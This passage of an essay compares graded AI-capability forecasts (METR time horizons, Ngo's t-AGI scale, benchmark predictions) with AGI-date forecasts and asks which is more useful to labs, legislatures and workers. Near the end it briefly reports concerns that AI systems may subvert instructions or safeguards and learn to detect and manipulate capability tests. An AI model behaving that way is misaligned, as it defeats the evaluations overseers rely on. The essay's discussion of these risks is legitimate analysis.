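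The ranked probability score rewards forecasts for being close. For example, two forecasters might each give the top bin 20%, with the first putting 70% on the middle bin and 10% on the bottom, and the second putting 10% on the middle and 70% on the bottom. If the top bin turns out to be correct, a rule that considers only the probability of the correct bin scores them equally. The ranked probability score, where lower is better, gives the first forecaster 0.65 and the second 1.13, because the first put most of the probability only one bin away.

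A score means little without something to compare it with. The table sets the poll beside three invented forecasts:

| Forecast for the bottom, middle and top bins | Score if bottom | Score if middle | Score if top |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR staff: 32%, 39%, 29% | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.61 |
| Equal chances: a third each | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.56 |
| Confident in the middle: 10%, 80%, 10% | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.82 |
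| Slow growth: 80%, 15%, 5% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 1.54 |

The staff's forecast scores almost the same as one that gives each bin equal probability, whatever the outcome. It still has some value, because choosing 16 and 32 hours as the thresholds required a view about how fast AI would improve. Someone who expected the seven-month trend to continue would have put most of the probability in the bottom bin and scored much worse if the result fell in the middle one.

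Three bins also lose information, since 17 hours and 31 hours get the same score. Cotra avoided this in January 2026 by forecasting a median of 24 hours for the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th percentile of about 40. With a full probability curve, a scorer can use the continuous ranked probability score, which in effect has infinitely many thresholds. The scorer then has to decide whether to measure distance in hours or in doublings. The gap between 32 and 64 hours is twice as long as the gap between 16 and 32, but each is one doubling. Doublings seem more sensible for a quantity that grows exponentially, as long as everyone agrees on the unit before the result is known.

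### Metaculus's AGI questions

Date forecasts can use the same scoring rules, with years as the bins. The difficulty is getting an outcome to score. Metaculus, a forecasting website, has a well-known question from 2020 about when the first general AI system will be announced. A single system has to meet four criteria:

- pass a two-hour Turing test, in which judges who are trying to catch it out can send text, images and audio;
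- assemble a complicated model car from instructions, when given suitable robotic hardware;
- average at least 90% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, with at least 75% in every subject;
- solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a coding benchmark, at the first attempt.

This is much more specific than "human-level AI", but the criteria have different problems. MMLU stopped being a useful measure of progress after leading models reached a 90% average in 2024. Its answer key also contains errors, especially in virology, so a system that gave the right answers could still score below 75% in that subject. Most developers moved from APPS to harder coding tests, so a system could meet that criterion without anyone publishing the result. The Turing test needs an organiser, judges and an AI that will pretend to be a person. The model car criterion tests robotics,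 which many definitions of AGI leave out.

Because one system must meet all four criteria, the date depends on whichever is met last, as with Legg's test for minimal AGI. A forecaster who expects AI to do all office work soon, but expects robots to struggle with small parts for another decade, should give a late date. Readers who see only the date could mistake it for scepticism about AI in general.

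Metaculus's companion question on "weakly general" AI has a similar problem. One criterion is passing a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize. Nobody ever won that prize, and the contest has not run since 2019. Another requires the system to explore the 1984 video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, which AI companies have little commercial reason to test.

Forecasters could make better use of both questions by predicting each criterion separately. The results would arrive at different times, and an obsolete test would invalidate only one forecast. Date forecasts also produce some evidence before AGI arrives, since each year without it counts against anyone who thought it likely by then. But someone whose median is 2045 may have given 2026 only a 1% chance, so that year's outcome provides almost no evidence about whether 2045 is a good estimate.

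Newer date questions can also be vague. In another informal poll, more than half of METR's staff had a median AGI date before the end of 2030, with AGI defined as the ability to automate 95% of the fully remote jobs of 2023. One reader objected that people disagree about how much the workers in those jobs contribute. Two forecasters with identical expectations about AI could therefore give different dates.

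### Grading the definitions

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) grades definitions of AGI by how well people could use them to settle a public claim that AGI has arrived. It marks each definition high, partial or low on five criteria: whether competent people could agree on the result of a test, whether the definition requires breadth, whether it states how much autonomy AGI needs, whether it specifies the standard or comparison group, and whether its meaning is stable over time.

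| Definition of AGI | Clear test | Breadth | Autonomy | Comparison | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outperforming people on tasks the claimant selects | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Outperforming people at most economically valuable work (OpenAI's charter) | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Google DeepMind's levels | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Matching a well-educated adult across all mental abilities | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
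| Learning unfamiliar skills efficiently (ARC-AGI) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

No definition gets the top score on every criterion. Aguilera Briones then applies the definitions to the claim that AI is already AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, only the first definition could support the claim. The economic definition was inconclusive without evidence that AI was replacing labour on a large scale, and the other three did not support the claim.

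The claim compares AI with a well-educated adult. That standard comes from a demanding definition that requires AI to match such an adult on every ability, but the claim rests on tests of only some of them. A defender could reply that an AI doing most of an educated adult's paid work is general enough, whatever its memory is like. Aguilera Briones accepts this argument as legitimate, but it supports choosing an easier definition, and its supporters should say so openly.

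Aguilera Briones alone chose the definitions, wrote the criteria and assigned the marks, and acknowledges that nobody has checked whether other graders would agree. The definition by Hendrycks and colleagues received a high mark for having a clear test, which seems generous because it relies on grading by hand. The verdict based on ARC-AGI quickly became outdated. It relied on a best competition score of 24% in 2025, but GPT-6 Astra has since scored 99.9% on a later version of the test.

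A good definition for settling public claims need not be the best one for forecasting. Aguilera Briones says forecasters would have reason to prefer a measure with a clear trend, even if it made a poor public standard. METR's time horizon is such a measure. It would probably score high on having a clear test and low on breadth. Its stability would be partial at best because, as with ARC-AGI, a new version changes the difficulty, so old and new scores are no longer directly comparable.

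Aguilera Briones also examines who writes a definition, who profits from the verdict, who decides whether a system qualifies and who can change the rules. These questions had commercial consequences for OpenAI and Microsoft. Public accounts indicate that, under their partnership terms from 2019, OpenAI made the initial decision about whether AGI had arrived. In October 2025 the companies announced that an independent expert panel would verify any such declaration. A verified declaration would end some of Microsoft's exclusive rights. In April 2026 they made Microsoft's licence non-exclusive and stopped tying the remaining payments to technological milestones, so the date of AGI now matters much less to their contract. They did not publicly explain why they made these changes.

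## Whether graded forecasts have been more accurate than AGI dates

Most graded forecasts resolve within a year or two, so many already have results. Most AGI dates are still in the future, and the few that have resolved are a biased sample because they are the earliest ones, and until AGI arrives a date can fail only by being too early. In 2024, for example, Elon Musk said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human the next year, and the programmer Victor Taelin offered to bet up to $100,000 that the company HOC would have AGI by the end of 2025. In *2025 in AI predictions*, Taylor marks Taelin's forecast false and Musk's mostly false.

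For now, the other dates can be checked only indirectly, by whether they stay stable, whether they are consistent with the same person's other forecasts, and whether the milestones they imply arrive on time.

### Ngo and Kokotajlo in 2023

In the comments on *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, Daniel Kokotajlo asked Richard Ngo how long it would take AI to act coherently over several days. Ngo's "very haphazard" estimate was that the task length at which AI beats most experts was about one second and would grow tenfold every 1.5 years, which means doubling every 5.4 months. He counted 10,000 seconds to a day and put multi-day coherence six or seven years away, in 2029 or 2030. He said a more careful study could persuade him to double or halve the 1.5 years.

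Kokotajlo expected growth to start slowly and then accelerate. He thought an AI that had mastered half-hour tasks would need only a little more training to manage much longer ones, and would by then be doing a large part of AI research. He wrote out both views, with a question mark beside Ngo's:

| Year | Ngo's t | Kokotajlo's t |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 second | 5 seconds |
| 2024 | 5 seconds | 15 seconds |
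| 2025 | 25 seconds | 100 seconds |
| 2026 | 100 seconds | 2,000 seconds (33 minutes) |
| 2027 | 500 seconds | Infinite |

Nobody measures t, so METR's time horizon has to serve as a proxy. Because the two quantities differ, the time horizon is better evidence of how fast t grew than of its level.

From 2023 to 2026, t grows 100-fold in Ngo's forecast and 400-fold in Kokotajlo's. On TH1, the horizons of models released since 2023 doubled every 165 days, which amounts to 100-fold growth in three years and matches Ngo's guess. On TH1.1 they doubled every 131 days, or about 330-fold growth, which is closer to Kokotajlo's forecast. Which forecast was more accurate therefore depends on which of METR's task suites is used. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) notes that the new doubling time is within the old one's confidence interval, but also that the interval allows for an entirely new set of tasks,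 whereas the two suites share many.

Kokotajlo was right that growth would accelerate, since horizons on both suites grew faster after 2024, but he expected too much acceleration. In his forecast, t grows 20-fold between 2025 and 2026, while METR's latest rate is about tenfold a year. His mechanism looks sound so far, since Mowshowitz reports that METR attributes most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI.

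A rough comparison of levels favours Kokotajlo as well. If visual computer use still lags software as much as it did in early 2025, a 27-hour horizon on software tasks corresponds to 16 to 40 minutes on visual computer use, and his figure for 2026 was 33 minutes. But his numbers were for "pretty much all relevant intellectual tasks", and AI still fails some tasks that take people seconds, so on a strict reading both men were too optimistic.

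Ngo's forecasts also disagreed with one another, even though he used a scale. His post called existing systems "a couple of years off" from 1-hour AGI, which meant about 2025. If t grew tenfold every 1.5 years, it would not reach an hour until late 2028.

### Ngo's predictions for the end of 2025

Ngo's post also listed ten things that he thought neural networks each had a more than 50% chance of doing by the end of 2025. He expected most of them within two years, but allowed 2.75 years because other people might grade more strictly.

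The only graded forecast with a clear result was wrong. Ngo predicted that AI would beat any human on any computer task that a typical white-collar worker can do in 10 minutes. Manifold's *Will LLMs be better than typical white-collar workers on all computer tasks* resolved "No" on January 17, 2026. Its creator had invited traders to suggest counterexamples, and one good counterexample was enough for a "No". One trader pointed out that a model can do well on the average ten-minute task and still fail the worst one. On a second market, Manifold's *Neural Nets will beat any human on computer tasks*, a trader gave the example of typing a best guess at where the US president is, which some people will always know better than an AI.

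This prediction also conflicts with Ngo's growth rate. At that rate, t would not reach ten minutes until mid-2027, and beating any human on any task is much harder than beating most experts on most tasks.

Two of the other predictions had markets whose prices before the deadline show what traders expected:

- **Doing better than most peer reviewers.** Manifold's *Neural nets will out-perform researchers on peer review by end of 2025* stood at 73%. Its creator planned to ask Ngo to compare AI with the median reviewer at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. One trader objected that much of the value of peer review comes from the few cases where a reviewer catches a serious flaw. The creator replied that the comparison was with real reviewers, and that more than 10% of the reviews in a quick look at rejected papers had made no substantial comment. Ngo was probably right by that low standard.
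- **Designing, coding and distributing whole apps.** Manifold's *Neural Nets will be able to design, code and distribute whole apps* stood at 29%, but it asked for more than Ngo did, such as 100,000 users or 10,000 people paying $1 each. Ngo had excluded only the most complex apps. With the best software horizons at about five hours by the end of 2025, he was probably right about simple ones.

The remaining seven are harder to grade:

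- **Human-level situational awareness**, which includes understanding that it is a neural network and how its actions affect the world. Ngo set no human score for AI to match.
- **Writing better plans than any human.** Ngo meant better on average across all the businesses that have hired the consultancy McKinsey. GDPval offers some support, since GPT-5.2 won or tied most of its comparisons with professionals from 44 occupations, and no single person could do that. But few of those tasks were plans for a whole business.
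- **Award-winning short stories and publishable 50,000-word books.** The answer depends on the award and the publisher.
- **Coherent five-minute films.** Ngo first said 20 minutes. He did not say how much a person could edit.
- **Passing the autonomous replication tests used on GPT-4.** These were existing tests, so this prediction is clearer than most. Ngo also expected that AI would still be unable to copy itself out of a secure server.
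- **Romance with chatbots.** Ngo predicted that 5% of American adults would report several romantic or sexual interactions with a chatbot, and 1% a strong emotional attachment. A representative survey could settle this.
- **Clear examples of AIs cooperating** without any training to work together. One good example would be enough.

Ngo's predictions about what AI would not do were more accurate. He expected the best people to remain better than AI at writing novels, doing manual labour, making scientific breakthroughs and robustly pursuing a plan over several days. He was right about multi-day plans, since AI's time horizon at 50% success was five hours. He was also right about breakthroughs, since the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came eleven months after his deadline.

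He expected AI to have proved at least one new theorem by then. Manifold's market *Neural Nets will generate at least 1 scientific breakthrough or novel theorem* stood at 38% before the deadline, while traders argued over whether a faster sorting routine found by a neural network already counted.

Kokotajlo replied that AI would be able to do everything on this second list by the end of 2027, except perhaps manual labour, which might take another year or two. His prediction about theorems came true a year early.

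These results are a weak test of the t-AGI scale. Ngo said the predictions were "mostly just based on my intuitions", and few of them follow from a value of t.

### METR's trend since March 2025

METR's trend is a better test because it gives numbers. The best model had a horizon of about one hour in March 2025. Twenty months later, Kinniment and colleagues put the best public models at up to 27 hours, which implies a doubling about every 4.2 months. The table extends four growth rates over the same 20 months:

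| Growth rate | Doubling time | Forecast for November 2026 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's main estimate, from models since 2019 | 7 months | 7 hours | 1.9 doublings too low |
| Ngo's guess from 2023 | 5.4 months | 13 hours | 1.1 doublings too low |
| A faster recent trend | 4 months | 32 hours | 0.2 doublings too high |
| METR's estimate from 2024 models only | 104 days | 58 hours | 1.1 doublings too high |

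The four-month forecast is very close, and Newsroom America describes METR's original plot by that rate. But METR's main estimate in March 2025 was a doubling time of seven months, and anyone relying on it would have expected about a quarter of the horizon METR later measured. A good trend line is easy to find afterwards, so a forecast shows skill only if the line was chosen beforehand.

The change of suite limits this test. The starting figure comes from TH1 and the final one from TH2, where most of the human times are estimates. If TH2 inflated horizons by a factor of more than about 1.8, the equivalent TH1 figure would be below 15 hours, and the seven-month forecast would be closer than the four-month one.

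A comparison within TH1.1 avoids this problem. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of one hour on that suite, and Claude Opus 4.6, released about a year later, had one of about 12 hours. If horizons had doubled every seven months, the later model's would have been 3.3 hours, and if they had doubled every four months, it would have been eight. Even the lower end of METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6, 5.3 hours, was above the seven-month forecast.

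TH2 may even have made recent horizons look shorter. At METR's latest rate, horizons grow more than fivefold in nine months. If a model had a horizon of 27 hours in November, that rate implies about five hours in February, when Opus 4.6 scored 12 hours on TH1.1. Either the 12-hour estimate was too high or tasks of the same length are harder for AI on TH2 than on TH1.1. Both explanations are compatible with horizons doubling much faster than every seven months.

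Individual forecasts of the horizon have mostly been somewhat too low. Taylor quotes Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who in 2025 expected horizons to double about every 170 days and reach two weeks (80 working hours) around the start of 2028. At METR's latest rate, they will reach that length in about May 2027, some eight months earlier than he expected. Julian Schrittwieser, an AI researcher, expected models to work autonomously for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026. Opus 4.6 had already passed eight hours at 50% success, but even a model with a 27-hour horizon at 50% probably has a horizon of less than eight hours at 80%.

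Even a numerical forecast is hard to grade early, as Cotra's record shows. In January 2026, the longest time horizon was about five hours, and the older trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra's median forecast was 24 hours. By early March that already seemed much too conservative to her, but METR's November figure was 27 hours, only 0.2 doublings higher, so her January forecast now looks better than her revision.

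Cotra's qualitative forecasts were no easier to grade. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scores ten of them five months early. One was that AI would be unable to get a paper into a top mathematics journal. She first thought the forecast had clearly failed, then found the evidence more ambiguous.

### Forecasts of benchmarks and milestones

Other near-term forecasts have missed in both directions. Taylor grades twelve predictions about 2025, nine of which overestimated AI or expected something too soon. One forecaster expected a score of 75% by the end of the year on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very difficult academic questions, but the best score was 37.2%. Another gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis. Taylor warns that the sample is biased, because people who publish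 bold short-term predictions tend to expect a lot from AI.

A longer scorecard for 2025 also shows that its forecasts overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark. The large exception was the easier tiers of FrontierMath, where the best score jumped from about 2% to about 24% roughly a week after the forecast. In 2026, AI solved open mathematical problems far earlier than almost everyone had forecast, so a general view of AI progress that was too optimistic about most benchmarks in 2025 would have been too pessimistic about mathematics a year later.

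Expert surveys show similar swings. A 2016 survey asked AI researchers when AI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of reaching each of 32 milestones. The median researcher expected AI to provide phone banking as well as a person by 2022 and to translate as well as a fluent amateur by 2023. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* marks neither as achieved, but says such grading is hard and subjective.

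The 2022 survey erred the other way, with some forecasts that were too late. A commenter on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey* found that ChatGPT had met several milestones within months that researchers had expected to take about five years. At least one had clearly happened before the survey came out. The commenter concluded that the 2016 respondents' reasonable record might have been luck. That seems too harsh a conclusion to draw from two surveys, but they do show that splitting AGI into concrete milestones doesn't guarantee good forecasts.

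### How AGI dates have moved

Many AGI dates have changed by years in a short time, and others have barely moved:

| Forecaster | Event | Earlier forecast | Later forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eli Lifland | Superhuman AI Researcher | March 2032 (made in 2025) | 2027 (November 2026) |
| AI researchers, in two surveys | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2060 (2022) | 2047 (2023) |
| Shane Legg | Minimal AGI | 50% by 2028 | 65% before 2028 (November 2026) |
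| Demis Hassabis | AGI | 3–5 years away (2025) | 2–3 years away (October 2026) |
| Dario Amodei | Something close to AGI | 2–3 years away | 2–3 years away, 20 months later |

Lifland's earlier date came from his group's model with his median settings. His forecast moved by about five years in roughly one year. He had allowed for some of this change by giving a 10% chance that the preceding stage, the Automated Coder, would arrive by mid-2027. If his new forecast is right, the outcome will be at the edge of what he considered plausible a year earlier.

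Kokotajlo's forecasts moved later after 2023, then back toward 2027. His 2023 table had t becoming infinite in 2027. *AI 2027* gave 2028 as a rough median for a superhuman coder, and later in 2025 he expected strong AGI in five to ten years. By November 2026, Lifland and colleagues, including Kokotajlo, all thought a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. Some of this movement reflects differences in the events being forecast, but the 2023 forecast may turn out to be more accurate than the later revisions.

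The AGI date forecast by Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has receded. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* found it suspicious that his estimate had stayed at two to three years away, and compared it with Musk's annual promises of self-driving cars. However, one delay of 20 months is weak evidence against his forecast. Someone who thinks AGI has the same chance of arriving each month until it does, with a median wait of 30 months, should expect a 63% chance of no AGI in the next 20 months. If none arrives, their median wait is still 30 months. Repeated delays would be much stronger evidence. Musk's forecast of AI smarter than any human has also slipped, from 2025 to 2026.

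Forecasting groups still give later dates than most company leaders. In February 2026, the Metaculus community gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and 50% by 2033, according to *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*. In an older survey that the commenter on Amodei cites, the median superforecaster gave a 50% chance by 2081. The Forecasting Research Institute's latest superforecaster median is 2047. The surveys asked different questions, so changed views explain only part of the 34-year difference.

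Some AGI forecasts include earlier milestones that have already come due. *AI 2027* predicted that AI agents in 2025 would handle errands such as ordering food but struggle to win many users. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* counts this as correct, citing the launch of ChatGPT agent, which booked a trip in its demonstration. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic five months ahead of the scenario. Both developments were on time or early, although in late 2025 the scenario's authors had pushed back their AGI dates.

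### A better format or just a shorter range

The record offers little evidence that the graded format makes people better forecasters. METR's trend, in which the time horizon doubles every seven months, implied that a 27-hour horizon would take 33 months to arrive. It took 20, so the forecast was about two-thirds too long. The error was only 13 months because the target was close. The same proportional error for an event ten years away would make a date forecast nearly seven years too late.

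Another of Kokotajlo's scenarios, *What 2026 Looks Like*, shows the effect of range without any scale. He wrote it in 2021 as a year-by-year story. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) grades its claims for three years:

| Year | Claims | Fully correct | Partly correct or ambiguous | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 9 | 78% | 11% | 11% |
| 2023 | 10 | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| 2024 | 16 | 44% | 25% | 31% |

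The share of fully correct claims falls as the story moves further from the year he wrote it. One person graded only 35 claims, but we would expect this pattern even if nothing but range affected accuracy.

Faster feedback probably improves forecasts, including date forecasts. The AI Futures Project revised its dates in November 2026 after a new measurement of research speed. Feedback does not always help at once, as Cotra's March revision shows, but a forecaster who sees a result every few months can at least discover that a growth rate is wrong. Someone who publishes only an AGI date has to look elsewhere for that evidence. This advantage of graded forecasts is real, but it comes from regular measurements, which date forecasters can also use.

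A fair test would give both formats the same quantity and the same range. For the best time horizon so far, which can only rise, the two are mathematically equivalent:

P(the horizon first reaches H by date d) = P(the best horizon at date d is at least H)

If someone thinks there is a 50% chance that the best horizon will reach 100 hours by the end of 2027, their median forecast for the best horizon on that date must also be 100 hours. Any systematic difference between people's answers to the two questions would therefore come from the question format.

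Researchers could randomly assign forecasters to one of four groups:

| | Results every quarter | No results until the end |
|---|---|---|
| Asked what level AI will reach by given dates | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| Asked when AI will reach given levels | Group 3 | Group 4 |

Every participant would forecast one, three and five years ahead. The researchers would convert all the answers into probabilities for the same events, then score them and a simple trend line with the same rule. Comparing the rows would isolate the effect of format, comparing the columns would isolate the effect of feedback, and comparing the three periods would show how accuracy changes as people forecast further ahead.

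The test would need a fixed task suite that stays hard enough for five years, or new suites that testers also run on the old models. It would also need to cover several quantities, such as performance in mathematics, performance in computer use and the share of freelance projects that AI can complete. Otherwise one surprise, such as the jump on FrontierMath, could decide the result for everyone.

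## Whether graded forecasts are more useful for decisions

A forecast can be useful without being unusually accurate, so long as it concerns the thing somebody has to decide. The argument that graded forecasts have this advantage runs as follows:

1. Decisions about AI depend on particular capabilities.
2. Those capabilities arrive at different times.
3. A graded forecast estimates when each one will arrive.
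4. Graded forecasts therefore support better decisions than a single AGI date.

The second premise holds, since AI proved the Riemann hypothesis while still failing some tasks that take people seconds. The third holds only for some scales. For example, a forecast that the best time horizon will reach 100 hours by the end of 2027 does not show when AI will be able to help make a biological weapon. Whether the first premise holds and which scale would satisfy the third both depend on who is deciding.

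### A laboratory setting safeguards

AI companies already tie their precautions to particular capabilities. Anthropic published the first framework for doing so in 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds. A model crosses one if it can:

- significantly help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons;
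- stand in for the world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop new ones;
- plausibly carry out sabotage, in a setting where people rely on it heavily, that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely;
- fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams.

The first threshold requires filters that block dangerous requests, among other things. The last requires security against the world's best-resourced attackers, which Anthropic is pursuing through "moonshot" research projects. That research has to start long before a model reaches the threshold, so a forecast for each threshold would help. With only an AGI date of 2030, the company would not have known which precautions to build first or that it would need the filters years earlier.

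OpenAI and Google DeepMind also grade each danger separately. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets "High" and "Critical" levels for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets "critical capability levels", one of which is the ability to automate the work of any Google team that improves AI. Neither these frameworks nor Anthropic's uses a time horizon or an AGI level as a trigger, although Google DeepMind has its own matrix of AGI levels.

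Anthropic's early policy came close to using a time horizon, since it tested autonomy with tasks that take an expert two to eight hours (Anthropic, 2026). In October 2024 the company stopped treating autonomy as an automatic trigger for stricter safeguards, because it no longer thought the abilities it had first considered were dangerous enough to need them. Five months later it stopped defining the tests for each safety level in advance, because capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". Its AI Safety Levels now describe only the precautions already in place.

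So the first three premises hold for a laboratory if it forecasts each dangerous capability separately. The conclusion also assumes that the laboratory will act on what it learns. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It commits to delaying a highly capable model only in certain cases, such as when it has a clear lead or all its competitors have strong safeguards. It says it might pause in other cases too, but a better forecast cannot remove the competitive pressure that led to this policy change.

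### A legislature setting duties

Lawmakers have mostly avoided the problem of measuring capability:

| Law | What brings a developer under its main duties |
|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, with further duties above $500 million in annual revenue |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Being a large frontier developer, with annual revenue above $500 million |
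| EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024 | Training a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁵ operations, which the Act presumes to pose systemic risk; the Commission can also designate models by their capabilities |

None of these laws relies on an AGI level or a time horizon. Computing power and revenue are graded quantities, but they measure the size of a project or company rather than what its AI can do. They are a reasonable choice because a developer knows both figures without running any tests. SB 53 leaves finer grading to large developers, who must publish the thresholds they use to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk.

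The drawback is that the same amount of computing power produces more capability each year. If software efficiency grows fivefold a year, as Kwa assumed, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 2 × 10²⁵ in a year and 4 × 10²⁴ in two, which is below even the EU's threshold. A legislature therefore needs a forecast of effective compute, or of a general index such as the ECI, to know when to revise its threshold.

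It also needs evidence about what happens inside companies. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting on matters such as how companies use AI in high-stakes decisions and how often AI systems subvert their instructions or safeguards. They stress that no single measure is enough. For example, wider use of AI in important decisions is more worrying if defects in its work are rising too.

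Lawmakers would have learned little from an AGI date about what to require, but it could have helped them judge how urgently to act, especially if it came with its uncertainty. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, makes this point in *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 essay published by Forethought. Daniel Kokotajlo's median year for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was then 2030. That year alone suggests leaving the matter to the next US president. But Kokotajlo's full distribution gave a 28% chance that it would happen in the current presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later still. A 28% chance is far too high to ignore, particularly as laws take time to come into force. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, when the best time horizon was about five hours. Before the Act took effect, the best time horizon had reached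 27 hours.

### A worker choosing what to learn

The most relevant scale for a worker is an automation curve for their own occupation, based on the tasks employers use AI for. It can show which parts of the job to stop specialising in. In 80,000 Hours' *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, a July 2026 podcast interview, Ord notes that radiologists spend less than half their time interpreting scans, although outsiders tend to think of that as the job. Mathematicians once spent about half their time on numerical calculation, and calculators took over that work without ending the profession.

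However, the third premise is weak here, because a curve of what AI can do leaves out prices, regulation and the new tasks that replace old ones. It may therefore be a poor guide to wages at the end of a four-year degree. Experience also matters. Ord suggests that even a superintelligent system might begin like a brilliant graduate, able to get any entry-level job but lacking the experience to run Apple. He guesses that it could take six months to 20 years to reach senior-level performance, depending on the job. If so, senior roles would be safer than junior ones for a while, which would be little help to someone who has to start in a junior role.

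A date helps with a different decision, whether to begin a long course at all. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 20%, defining it as AI that could take over the world if its aims went wrong and that doubles the pace of scientific progress. If its arrival would make a five-year plan worthless, that chance reduces the plan's expected value by a fifth. The plan is still worth choosing if it would otherwise be more than 25% better than the short alternative. But a translator may lose most of their work long before transformative AI arrives, in which case its date would be much too late to guide their choice.

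### The case for keeping a date

The first argument for a date is that people understand it. A minister can remember "around 2030" but would need a briefing to understand a capability profile with ten scores. A date can also be useful when the concept behind it is vague. Ord compares AGI to a cloud around a mountain. Hikers can't identify the step at which they enter the cloud, but they know to bring ropes for the poor visibility.

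Ord adds that the concept becomes less useful near the boundary, where he thinks we already are. He is also unenthusiastic about single numbers. A date is easy to communicate but often misunderstood. Most people would take "four years" to mean between three and five, when the forecaster may see a 10% chance of one year and a 10% chance of more than 25. If the named year then passes without AGI, the public may dismiss everyone who warned about AI.

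The second argument is that people planning long projects need to know roughly how much time they have, which a scale without an endpoint does not show. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real impact, and research fields and treaties can take longer. The argument is strong, but it supports a probability distribution over dates more than a single year.

The third argument concerns sudden jumps in AI progress. Tom Davidson, who built the takeoff model described earlier, thinks the most likely result of AI improving itself is about five years of progress in one year, followed by a plateau. AI would then take about ten weeks to move between levels that would normally be a year apart. METR's review of Anthropic took 11 weeks. At that speed, a review of the same length would span more than a year of ordinary progress, and its findings would be badly out of date on publication.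 Society would also lose the chance to learn from weaker versions of the technology, as it learned from slow cars and muskets.

In that case the intermediate levels would be nearly useless as warnings, and the most valuable forecast would be the date when the jump begins, which is a date for automated AI research rather than for AGI. The levels before the jump would still matter, because AI's growing contribution to research is the best available sign that the jump is coming.

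### Ord's common mistakes

Ord's account of how people go wrong about AGI timelines is useful here because grading fixes some of the mistakes and encourages others.

Graded forecasts help people avoid using the same word for different events and assuming that capabilities arrive together. Ord says that ten years ago, people would have expected an AI that could prove new theorems to also be able to run a café.

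A scale also makes two other mistakes easier. People tend to treat the current benchmark as the last one. AI mastered handwritten digits, then photographs, then competition mathematics, and each time more remained to be done. Ord used to think one more benchmark might be enough and now wonders whether there could be ten. People also extrapolate a trend without knowing where it should end. Even if METR's trend continues perfectly, nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to AGI.

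Neither a single date nor a graded forecast prevents two other mistakes. Some forecasters predict when companies could build a system rather than when they will. If governments then ban it, these forecasters can say they would have been right, and nobody can check. Other people treat uncertainty about the date as permission to assume whatever date they like. Ord compares them to a mayor whose experts disagree about whether a volcano will erupt within a year or in ten. The town needs both an evacuation plan for an early eruption and earthworks for a later one.

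### Training towards the measure

Once a score matters, developers have a reason to raise it, and they can distort it without cheating. Reinforcement learning has improved models most on tasks where a computer can check the answers. Ord says that learning to run a café this way might take 100,000 unprofitable cafés. Testers also find automatic checking convenient, so scales built from automatically checked tasks will tend to rise faster than the abilities they are meant to represent.

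Thresholds that trigger duties create the opposite incentive. A company might stop training just short of 10²⁶ operations, or try less hard to bring out a model's dangerous abilities in a test. Anthropic also warns that AI systems may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

Private tests that change often are one defence. In 2024 Anthropic replaced its prespecified tests with a requirement to argue, from all the evidence, that a model is far enough below each threshold. Such a requirement is harder to game, but its outcome is also harder for outsiders to forecast or resolve. By February 2026, Anthropic was finding it increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and said the judgement was more subjective than it would like. It had already promised a report on sabotage risks for every future model clearly more capable than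 Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model had crossed the threshold. That seems sensible when measurements cannot establish which models have crossed it.

### Somebody still has to draw a line

A company that uses a graded scale still needs a threshold, because it must either delay a release or not. Anthropic writes in its policy that its threshold for dramatically accelerated AI research "has proven difficult to operationalize", and it changed the definition twice in under five months. The February 2026 version referred to compressing two years of progress into one. In April, Anthropic clarified that this meant twice the progress in AI capabilities, not twice the productivity of researchers. If effective compute normally grows 9-fold in a year, doubling the rate of progress would mean roughly 81-fold growth. In July, Anthropic excluded cases in which AI speeds up research but the overall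 pace stays constant or slows.

The twofold threshold also looks more precise than the evidence allows. METR's estimates of how much faster progress had become at Anthropic ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, so they fall on both sides of it. Still, disagreement about this threshold is more useful than disagreement about AGI, because people can argue about a single ratio and what would change it. Anthropic suggests adding earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds with lighter requirements, which would make an error at any one threshold do less harm.

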